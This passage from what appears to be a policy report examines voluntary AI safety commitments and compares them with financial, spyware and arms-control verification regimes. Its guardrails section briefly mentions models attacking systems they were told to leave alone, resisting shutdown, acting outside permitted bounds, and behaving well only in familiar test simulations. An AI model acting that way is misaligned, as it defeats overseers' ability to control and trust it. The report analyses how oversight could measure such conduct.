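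Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. The scores measure what companies wrote, so a company with good private practices but little detail in its document would score badly. Companies also sometimes do less than they promise. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its evaluations, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. xAI had also removed specific capability thresholds from its draft framework, and Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

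### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, calling the release a preview. It published a six-page model card about three weeks later and a longer report in late June, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

On 29 August a cross-party group of parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63 signatories, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They argued that a model is deployed once anyone on the internet can use it, whatever the developer calls it. They asked Google to accept that definition, set a timetable for future safety reports, and say which outside parties had tested each model and when.

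Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that AISI had tested Gemini 2.5, which the company had previously refused to confirm to journalists. That was a useful disclosure. But the letter could not settle the dispute, because the commitments don't define deployment or say how soon after a release a company must explain who tested the model, and no one had the authority to interpret them. In July, an MP had asked for the government's assessment of Google's compliance. The minister replied that she expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that AISI was discussing the frameworks with developers (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025).

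Companies had also been slow to keep an earlier promise. Four developers agreed at Bletchley in November 2023 to let governments test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given AISI that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). All the leading American developers whose models AISI wanted to test later gave it access, so the promise was useful, but it took longer to fulfil than ministers had hoped.

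### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into levels of capability, each requiring stronger safeguards than the last. If the company could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time, it would pause development and deployment, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a version that omitted the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Supporters of a treaty make the same argument. The change suggests that a promise to give up a commercial advantage may last only until keeping it becomes expensive.

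It is hard to say whether Anthropic broke its Seoul commitments. In Seoul, it had promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. But the commitments allowed companies to change their approach if they gave reasons, and Anthropic did. Under the new policy, outsiders can no longer hold the company to a promise to stop. The policy is better in one respect, because it provides for published risk reports and outside review of them, so outsiders can learn more about Anthropic's decisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers how to choose the reviewers and what access they should have.

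The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so companies may dispute its judgement. Signing the Seoul commitments was a poor guide to a company's grade. Anthropic came top with a C+, but xAI and Mistral, which had both signed, received an F, while Alibaba, which had not, received a D-.

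The Seoul promises have had a more lasting effect through legislation. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and lets the state fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. The EU's code of practice requires frameworks too. The voluntary documents gave legislators a starting point, but a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less in the next version.

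### A score for 16 companies

In July 2023 the Biden administration began collecting voluntary commitments from AI companies on subjects such as testing, security and the labelling of AI-generated content. Sixteen companies had signed by July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic check of companies' behaviour against such promises. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company had paid outsiders to test its models or ran a programme to detect insider threats.

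Two researchers each answered every question for each company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. A company scored a point only if it had published evidence that it had kept that part of the promise.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83% and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored 13%.

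| Promise | Average score or share of companies | What may explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report what models can do | All 16 companies | Companies want customers to know |
| Label AI-generated sound and images | 84% among the eight companies that make such models | An industry standard already existed |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% | Eight companies scored nothing |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% | Companies may keep good security secret |
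| Share information with government | Two of 16 companies | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements with the American institute |

The paper's results section gives 22.9% for the protection of model weights, but only the abstract's 17% fits the individual scores the paper describes.

The study cannot show how much the promises changed companies' behaviour. Companies had commercial reasons to describe their models' abilities and would probably have done so without the promises. A low score may also mean that a company did the work but did not report it. Still, companies did best where keeping the promise helped them sell a product or where a common standard set out what to do. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that only some of the 16 companies said they would stick to the commitments when asked after Donald Trump's election.

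### The White House accord and the Dumfries House Principles

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring worked, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for the results.

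All six companies had also signed the Seoul commitments, although Nvidia signed only after the summit. The accord is stronger on outside checks than the Seoul text, which called for them only "as appropriate". But it sets no thresholds and includes no promise to withhold a dangerous model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement does not establish a common auditor or a single method of testing. Two companies could therefore pass audits that measured different things. Financial audits have a similar weakness, because businesses pay their own auditors, but those auditors work to common rules and can lose their licences.

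CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed with the White House to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

The next day King Charles held a reception at Buckingham Palace to launch the Dumfries House Principles. Representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended, according to an AP story carried by WSOC-TV. The principles came out of a meeting at the king's Scottish house in September and confidential discussions afterwards. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that promotes relations between America and Europe, coordinated the work.

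ABC Color's *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026) lists all ten principles. One calls for rigorous testing of capabilities that could cause serious or irreversible harm. Another is that people must remain responsible for decisions to kill or convict somebody, or to deny them medical care or liberty. The rest are broader and cover fair sharing of benefits, satisfying work and education. The principles are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation.

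| Promise | What an outsider can check | Who checks | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seoul commitments | Whether a framework exists, what it says and how it has changed | Volunteers, such as METR | February 2025 for the framework |
| White House accord | Whether the company has an auditor and a board committee; the audit results only if the company publishes them | An auditor the company chooses, who reports to its board | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
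| Dumfries House Principles | Very little, because the principles require no particular test or report | Nobody | None |

By this measure the American accord is the more useful of the two recent texts, even though the administration that produced it dislikes regulation. The Dumfries House Principles may help British diplomats show that companies accept the idea of human control, but a company could ignore most of them and nobody could prove it.

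### The Financial Stability Board and bank capital

Burnham's model for the Compact is the G20's response to the financial crisis. When leaders met in London in April 2009, banks were operating across borders and no government wanted to hand its banks to an international regulator. The leaders opened the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 had set up in 1999, to all G20 members, gave it more responsibilities and renamed it the Financial Stability Board (FSB).

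The FSB has a small secretariat in Basel. Its charter creates no legal rights or obligations, but its members agree to apply international financial standards and to undergo peer review. Officials from other members collect information about a country's rules, identify gaps, discuss a draft report with that country's officials and then publish it. Some reviews cover a single country, while others compare all members on one subject, such as bankers' pay.

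Even so, countries have missed deadlines. In September 2009 G20 leaders promised that standardised derivatives contracts would go through clearing houses by the end of 2012. Clearing houses stand between buyer and seller, so that the collapse of one firm is less likely to ruin the other. Most members were late, and progress reports by the Financial Stability Board (FSB) showed which reforms each of them had yet to make. The largest financial centres introduced clearing rules over the next few years.

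The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets more detailed standards for capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Under Basel III, agreed after the 2008 financial crisis, a bank needs high-quality capital worth at least 4.5% of its risk-adjusted assets, plus a buffer of 2.5%. A bank with £100 billion of risk-adjusted assets would need £7 billion. The committee cannot enforce this standard, but its members put it into their own law, which national supervisors can enforce against banks.

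Since 2012, teams from other countries have compared each member's rules with the standard and publicly graded them on a four-point scale from compliant to non-compliant. Several countries corrected their rules while being assessed. The average ratio of high-quality capital at large international banks also rose from about 7% in 2011 to about 13% a decade later. The reviews can explain only part of this rise, because investors and national regulators wanted safer banks after the crisis anyway.

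The big jurisdictions have been harder to influence. In 2014 the assessors found the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade, partly because it exempted banks from a capital charge on derivatives they traded with many ordinary companies. The EU kept the exemption. American regulators did not propose their version of the last part of Basel III until July 2023, after the committee's deadline, and banks strongly opposed it. In January 2025 Britain postponed its own version until 2027 to see what the United States would do. A British government that does this will find it difficult to ask other countries to act on AI without waiting for the United States.

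### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989 to combat money laundering, puts more pressure on countries. Its 40 recommendations require, for example, that banks verify their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions. About 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow them, although the FATF has only 40 members.

Countries check each other through mutual evaluations. Assessors compare a country's laws with the recommendations, then visit and question officials, police and banks to find out whether the laws work. They publish grades for the laws and for how well they work. A country that does badly usually gets about a year to improve. If it has not improved enough by then, the FATF can put it on the "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring and agree an action plan with it. A separate blacklist covers the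 most serious cases, such as North Korea.

Foreign banks put much of the pressure on a country grey-listed by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), even though the listing does not require other countries to impose sanctions. The banks' own regulators may punish them for handling dirty money, so they ask customers from the listed country more questions, take longer over payments, and sometimes refuse the business. In *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022), Julia Morse argues that this market pressure explains much of the FATF's influence over national laws.

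In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that gray-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. They used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Listed countries often have other problems that put off investors, and although the paper tries to adjust for them, the true effect may be smaller.

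South Africa is a good example of how governments respond. After a poor evaluation in 2021, its parliament rushed through changes to several laws at the end of 2022 to keep the country off the FATF's list. The FATF listed it anyway in February 2023 and gave it 22 actions to complete. South Africa completed them and left the list in October 2025. But a government can change its laws and prosecute more people without reducing money laundering much, and the amount laundered is very hard to measure.

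The pressure also depends on which country is being judged. In 2016 assessors gave the United States the lowest grade for failing to record who really owns American companies. The country has never been on the grey list, and few banks could stop using the dollar if it were. Congress passed a law in 2021 to collect the information, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies.

### The Pall Mall Process

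Britain has already tried to agree rules for another dangerous technology that private companies sell. In February 2024, it and France launched the Pall Mall Process to deal with commercial hacking tools, including spyware that can read the messages on a person's phone and switch on its microphone. Governments buy such tools to investigate terrorists and criminals, but some have used them against journalists and political opponents.

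More than twenty governments endorsed the opening declaration, along with technology companies and campaign groups. In April 2025 participating governments agreed a voluntary code of practice for states. They said they would use the tools lawfully and for legitimate purposes, supervise the officials who use them, control exports, and consider penalties for irresponsible sellers. The process has given governments a shared definition of the problem and a list of actions to address it. Many of them had previously treated spyware purely as a matter for their intelligence agencies.

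There is much less evidence that the Pall Mall Process has changed how anyone buys or uses spyware. Its code has no peer review, grades or list of countries that ignore it. Israel, home to some of the best-known spyware sellers, did not endorse the declaration. Italy took part in the process, but in 2025 an Italian parliamentary committee confirmed that the country's intelligence services had used spyware from the company Paragon on activists who rescue migrants. The pressure in that case came from WhatsApp, which had warned the people whose phones were attacked, and from researchers and journalists.

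American measures outside the process have hurt sellers more directly. In 2021 the US government restricted exports of American technology to NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, and in 2024 it imposed financial sanctions on people and companies linked to Intellexa, another seller. The sellers lost suppliers, customers and access to banks as a result. A voluntary code could help governments agree on whom to penalise, but only if somebody has the job of recording who breaks it.

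### What the four guardrails would need

These precedents suggest that a promise without legal force is more likely to change behaviour if outsiders can apply a public test, a reviewer is assigned to apply it, and third parties penalise those who fail. The FATF has all three, at least for smaller economies. The Basel Committee has a precise test and good reviewers, but markets may not penalise a large jurisdiction that fails it. The Seoul commitments produced documents for outsiders to read, but the reviewers were volunteers and companies lost little by doing badly. The Pall Mall Process does not yet have a reviewer.

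Burnham's four guardrails could meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Guardrail | Possible public test | Possible reviewer | Who could impose a cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human control | How often a model attacks systems it was told to leave alone, or resists being shut down, in an agreed simulation | AISI and other members of the Network | Government buyers and insurers |
| Openness | Whether the developer reported an incident within an agreed number of hours | National cyber agencies, which could compare developers' reports with victims' | Customers and investors |
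| Independent checks | Whether a qualified outsider had the model for an agreed number of days before release | A body that publishes the answer after every major release | Government buyers |
| Public benefit | Whether a company verified who its largest customers were | National regulators or auditors | Cloud and payment companies |

Independent checks look the most promising. The test, whether a model has been independently checked, is simple enough for negotiators to agree on, and publishing the answer would not reveal how to misuse the model. G20 governments could then refuse to buy models that had not been checked. That would have given the parliamentarians who complained about Gemini a clear answer, and Google a financial reason to provide one sooner. The test would show only that somebody had examined the model, and the quality of the examination would depend on the common methods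 that Britain and the rest of the Network are still writing.

Openness is nearly as good in theory, but a reviewer can't tell whether a developer reported an incident on time if nobody else knows it happened. Comparing reports from developers and victims would expose some omissions, but incidents that stayed inside a company would be much harder to find, and a penalty for reporting late might encourage the company to hide them altogether. The penalty for concealing an incident should therefore be much larger than the penalty for having one.

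Testers can already measure some of what human control requires, since AISI has compared how often OpenAI's models act outside their permitted bounds. But there is no agreed limit on how often this can happen, and a developer could train a model to behave well in a familiar simulation. Negotiators could first ask for the results to be published and agree a limit later. Bank supervisors similarly had to agree how to measure capital before they could agree how much a bank needed.

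The public benefit guardrail is closest to the Dumfries House Principles, and nobody could devise a useful test of whether AI is "a force for good". Vetting customers is the exception, because banks already do it under the FATF's rules. But a bank loses only a small part of its business when it turns away a risky foreign customer, whereas some of the cloud companies that would have to turn away a careless AI developer have invested in that developer, and others compete with it.

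A G20 review would also have to judge governments, as the FSB does, because companies are not members. It could ask whether each government receives incident reports from its developers and whether independent testers have access to their models. The FATF takes years to evaluate every country it covers, which would be far too slow for AI, so the review would have to be short and annual. A country with no frontier developers would pass easily, and a bad report would put the least pressure on the United States and China. It could still influence their companies if other governments considered it when deciding what to buy.

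In 2009 the leaders named their reviewer at the summit where they made their promises. If Burnham wants anyone to check on the Compact after Britain's presidency ends, the text will need to specify who will carry out the first review and when they will publish it.

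## What weapons and aviation treaties show about inspection

Financial reviewers usually deal with officials who show them what they ask to see, but weapons inspectors have to allow for a government that is hiding something. They therefore need the right to enter buildings, a way to measure what they find there, and somebody to report it to, and states have been slow to grant all three.

| Agreement | First proposal or formal talks | In force | Who checks |
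| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1958 | 1970 | Inspectors from the IAEA, in countries without nuclear weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1968 | 1975 | Nobody |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 1997 | Inspectors from a dedicated agency in The Hague |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1958 | 1963 | Each government, with its own instruments |
| Chicago Convention on aviation | 1944 | 1947 | Auditors from a UN agency, but only since the 1990s |

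The three quickest agreements gave nobody the right to inspect sites in other countries. Negotiators needed 12 years for the nuclear treaty and 17 for the chemical one. Burnham has less than a year before G20 leaders meet in Manchester, so the Compact could start work on inspection by then but would be unlikely to finish it.

### How nuclear safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert civil nuclear material into bombs. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept these checks, called safeguards.

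A country first declares what nuclear material it has and where. It also sends the IAEA the design of each facility, including the route material takes through the building. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, a government should provide preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a facility. The agency can then plan where to measure material and put cameras before any material arrives.

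The next step is accounting. Suppose a store begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and sends out 30 kg, so it should end the year with 90 kg. If the operator can find only 81 kg, 9 kg is missing. This calculation is easy when the plutonium is in sealed containers, but harder at a plant that dissolves used fuel in acid, because the operator has to estimate how much is in the tanks and pipes. If such a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% is 8 kg.

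Inspectors therefore visit to check the accounts. They count and weigh items, take samples for laboratory analysis, and examine the agency's seals and camera recordings. The glossary lists tricks they should look for, such as replacing missing fuel with dummies or borrowing material from another site until the inspectors leave. According to the IAEA's own summary, the agency carried out more than 3,000 of these checks at over 1,300 places in 2024.

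IAEA staff assess each country every year, but they cannot punish anyone. The director general reports a suspected breach to the agency's 35-country Board of Governors, which can find that the country has broken its agreement and refer the case to the UN Security Council. When the board referred Iran in 2006, the Council ordered it to stop some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

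### Why it helps that uranium is countable

Inspectors need to know how much missing nuclear material matters. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium is highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the explosion.

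The 25 kg refers only to the uranium-235 in the metal. Before the attacks of June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. At 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities. This is why The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* describes the stock as enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

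The significant quantity also determines how often inspectors visit. Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that inspectors should come often enough to stop a country removing that much between visits. He notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and he considers the agency badly underfunded already. The official figure therefore depends on what governments will pay as well as on physics.

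The glossary also estimates that a well-prepared country could turn highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days. The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month (IAEA, 2025). A cheating country that already had the metal might therefore finish the components before the next inspection, though it would risk detection soon afterwards.

Nuclear safeguards work as well as they do because every nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. The plants are expensive and difficult to hide. Inspectors can find out when material is missing from a store, and instruments can measure the radiation it gives off. The trained parameters of an AI model have none of these advantages. A thief can copy them and leave the originals in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing. AI chips are more like uranium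 because they are scarce and can be counted, but the same chip can run both harmless and dangerous programs.

The agency has also been able to keep its uranium figures unchanged since 1980 because the amount a bomb needs has not changed much. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that AI training becomes three times more efficient each year. If bombs improved at that rate, inspectors would have to cut their 8 kg figure for plutonium to less than 1 kg within two years.

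### From the Baruch Plan to Iraq

The first attempt at nuclear control was much more ambitious. In November 1945 Clement Attlee joined the American and Canadian leaders in calling for a UN commission on atomic energy. In June 1946 the American representative on that commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines. No country could have used a veto to escape punishment for a breach. The United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working.

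The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and would not give up its veto. In December the commission backed the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it got no further in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Britain had voted for the plan, but in January 1947 a small group of ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb. Congress had cut Britain off from American nuclear information in August 1946, which gave them another reason to build one.

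The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union, which was behind, to accept controls while the United States still had its atomic weapons. A treaty that froze AI development would put China in a similar position, so the order of concessions matters as much as the final terms.

The eventual system left nuclear plants in national hands and gave the IAEA only the task of checking them. Under the NPT, Britain and the other four recognised nuclear powers are exempt from compulsory inspection and let inspectors into civil sites only by voluntary agreement. Britain is also one of the three governments that hold the treaty's original text. A similar exemption would not suit AI, because the countries with the most dangerous models are the ones that inspectors would most need to visit.

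Iraq exposed a weakness in the early rules. It belonged to the NPT and had passed its inspections, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered that it had been secretly enriching uranium, partly at Tuwaitha, a site they had visited for years. Under those rules, inspectors went mainly to the places where Iraq had declared nuclear material, and the secret work was in other buildings.

The agency began a reform programme in 1993, and its board approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. A country that accepts the protocol must declare more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces of uranium. If everything they learn is consistent, the agency can conclude that all the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. As of June 2026, it had reached that conclusion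 for 75 countries and was still evaluating 63 others, according to the EU diplomatic service's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*.

The new protocol came six years after the discovery in Iraq, and each country could still decide whether to accept it. An AI inspectorate that visited only declared data centres would have the same weakness, so the first agreement should also cover undeclared sites.

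Better inspection did not guarantee that governments would act on the findings. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. Britain and the United States invaded less than two weeks later, and their own searches afterwards found no such programme.

### Inspectors shut out of Iran

Safeguards still operate across most of the world. The IAEA counted 191 countries with safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025. But the system is failing in one of its most important cases.

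On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. Before the bombing, inspectors had visited Iran's facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran has kept them out of the bombed sites since. In November 2026 the agency still could not say where 440.9 kg of Iran's enriched uranium was, or whether Iran had diverted any of it. Since February, inspectors had worked only at the Bushehr power station, according to the four Western governments quoted in Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*.

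The board did not refer Iran to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after finding the breach. Britain proposed the resolution with France, Germany and the United States, and it passed by 23 votes to three. Russia and China, which can both veto Council resolutions, voted against it.

Iran says that attacks and the threat of more have made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026). It also accuses the United States and Israel of hiding their military plans behind the inspectors' authority. Iran has reason to make this complaint whether or not it is true, and it had failed to answer the inspectors' questions long before the bombing. Still, other governments have now seen a country's declared facilities attacked. The MIRI draft would gather AI chips at declared sites, and a government that feared an attack might hide some of its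 chips.

Countries have also struggled to agree at conferences reviewing the NPT. The one in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without a final document, according to the Associated Press' *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). Negotiators had already removed wording about Iran's non-compliance from the draft, Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reported. The inspectors did not need that document to keep working elsewhere. A permanent agency with its own legal powers can continue after a failed summit, while a G20 promise might not.

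### A ban on biological weapons without inspectors

Britain can take much of the credit for the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1968 it proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, because governments seemed likely to agree on a biological ban sooner, and in 1969 it produced a draft treaty. The Soviet Union at first insisted on banning both together, but dropped this demand in 1971. The convention opened for signature in 1972 and prohibits countries from developing, making or keeping biological weapons.

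Negotiators weakened the British draft, which would have let the UN secretary-general investigate an alleged attack. The final text provides for no inspectorate, and a country with a complaint is to take it to the Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that looked after the treaty, along with Britain and the United States. Soon after signing, it expanded its secret weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and used a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat as cover. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat, and other governments had no right to inspect the site.

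Outsiders learned the scale of the programme from a defector rather than an inspection. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, came to Britain in 1989 and described it to British intelligence. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Britain, the United States and Russia then agreed to visit each other's sites, but Russia kept its military laboratories closed to visitors, and the visits stopped within a few years.

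Governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. By 2001 they had a draft that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories, accept visits and allow investigations. Britain supported the effort, but the United States rejected the draft that July. American officials argued that the inspections would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories without catching a determined cheat.

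The second half of that argument is hard to dismiss. A laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample, using equipment that also makes vaccines, and destroy it before inspectors arrive. Inspectors could not set a threshold weight for anthrax like the 8 kg used for plutonium. AI companies present similar problems, because researchers use the same machines for medical models and cyberattack tools, and an inspector would learn valuable secrets just by reading the code. But even if inspections had missed things, they could have made a secret biological weapons programme more expensive and riskier to run.

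The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties but still has no independent inspection body (Prior, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, 2026). A working group is trying to settle seven subjects, including compliance and verification, before a review conference in 2027. The group had five negotiating days left after its August session, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

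The ban on biological weapons has done some good. Governments no longer boast of having them, and a scientist asked to make them knows the work is illegal. A principle of human control over AI might have a similar effect on engineers, particularly if it came with protection for whistleblowers. Pasechnik's case suggests how much a single insider can reveal, and Britain could offer that protection without waiting for inspectors.

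### What chemical weapons inspectors achieved

The Chemical Weapons Convention took longer to negotiate, but it provides for inspections. It created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which now has 193 member countries, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Members declare their weapons and destroy them while inspectors watch. They also declare factories that handle more than set amounts of listed chemicals, and inspectors visit those too, including privately owned ones.

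The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the unusually strong power to demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country at short notice. The host cannot refuse outright. Under a rule called managed access, it can protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment or removing papers, as long as it finds another way to answer the inspectors' concerns.

Britain helped make challenge inspections acceptable. It proposed a compromise on them in 1986, then rehearsed them at its own military sites to find out what inspectors would see and what its officials could safely hide. These rehearsals are probably the most useful British precedent in any of these treaties. AISI could organise a similar rehearsal at a British data centre, with officials playing foreign inspectors and a company trying to protect its code. It would cost little and need only the company's permission.

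By July 2023, the eight countries that had declared stockpiles of chemical weapons had destroyed them all, more than 70,000 tonnes, and inspectors had verified the destruction. Few disarmament treaties have achieved as much, but the inspectors could verify only the stocks that governments had declared.

Syria declared only some of its weapons when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under heavy international pressure. It listed 26 sites. Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* describes how the OPCW verified the destruction of the declared stockpile by the following year, yet President Bashar al-Assad's forces went on using chemical weapons. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, the first time they had done so to any country. The suspension embarrassed Assad but did not stop him hiding the remaining weapons.

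Inspectors found dozens of hidden bombs and rockets only in May 2026, after Assad fell and the new government let them in. OPCW members restored Syria's vote in July, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). A UN official said in the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* that more than 100 other sites may have had some part in the programme. Syria destroyed 42 munitions in August, and Britain has given £3.5 million for the clean-up since Assad fell, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

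Russia is a harder case because it is too powerful to punish easily. The OPCW confirmed in 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Six months later, Russian agents used the nerve agent Novichok in Salisbury, and Dawn Sturgess later died from it. Russia denies responsibility. Britain called a special meeting of the convention's members in June 2018, and they voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify who was behind chemical attacks, which its inspectors had generally been unable to do before. In its November 2026 *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain's Department for Energy Security & Net Zero asked the OPCW to use that power in Ukraine.

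No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection of Russia or anyone else. Requesting one means publicly accusing another country of cheating, and an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser. An AI agreement might avoid this by having inspectors choose some sites at random, so that a visit would not imply suspicion.

Inspectors also need a reliable income. In October 2026 the OPCW's new head warned that the organisation was running out of money because members, particularly the United States, were paying late. She said it might have to cut back core work, including in Syria. An AI agency that depended on annual payments from the United States would be in a weak position to criticise an American company.

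### The ban on tests that outsiders could detect

The Partial Test Ban Treaty avoided the need for inspections. Nuclear tests in the 1950s spread radioactive fallout around the world, and in October 1958 Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union began talks in Geneva on banning them completely. The talks stalled over underground tests because these were harder to detect. Aircraft can collect debris from an explosion in the air thousands of miles away, but a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake to distant instruments.

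The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. By early 1963 they were asking for seven visits a year. The Soviet Union, which feared the Americans would use the visits for spying, was offering two or three.

Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, had been pressing the American and Soviet governments for years to agree a ban on nuclear tests. On a visit to Moscow in 1959 he suggested a small fixed number of inspections. In March 1963 he wrote to President Kennedy urging another attempt, and the following month they sent a joint letter to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. British and American negotiators went to Moscow in July and reached agreement in ten days by leaving out underground tests and banning only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could detect for itself.

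Macmillan's role in the test ban talks is the best precedent for Burnham's idea of Britain as an honest broker, but the comparison makes Burnham's position look slightly stronger than it is. Britain had nuclear weapons, which gave Macmillan a seat in the talks, whereas Burnham has no British frontier developer whose work he could offer to restrict. The Cuban missile crisis had also frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev nine months before the treaty. Macmillan kept the idea of a ban under discussion until they were willing to agree to one, but he could not have brought about that willingness himself.

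British scientists also set up an array of seismometers at Eskdalemuir in Scotland in 1962 to help tell explosions from earthquakes. Research of this kind was not enough to secure a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963, but it made a later one easier to check. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is still not in force, but its worldwide network of sensors already works. AISI's measurements could similarly become useful if governments later want a stricter agreement.

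The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. The superpowers moved their tests underground. France and China did not sign, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

Outsiders could also see whether AI developers were meeting some of their obligations. Anyone can see that a company has released a model, and can ask whether an independent tester had access to it first. If an AI agent attacks a hospital, the hospital has its own records of the break-in. G20 members could therefore agree on rules for releasing models and for harm to outsiders without admitting inspectors.

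What a company does with a model before release is the equivalent of an underground nuclear test. This includes Burnham's greatest fear, AI that builds its own successors. A treaty confined to visible acts would not cover it, and could make matters worse if developers responded by keeping their best models in-house for longer. Such a treaty is still worth having if nothing else can pass by November 2027, but its supporters should expect some work to move out of its reach.

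### How aviation audits governments

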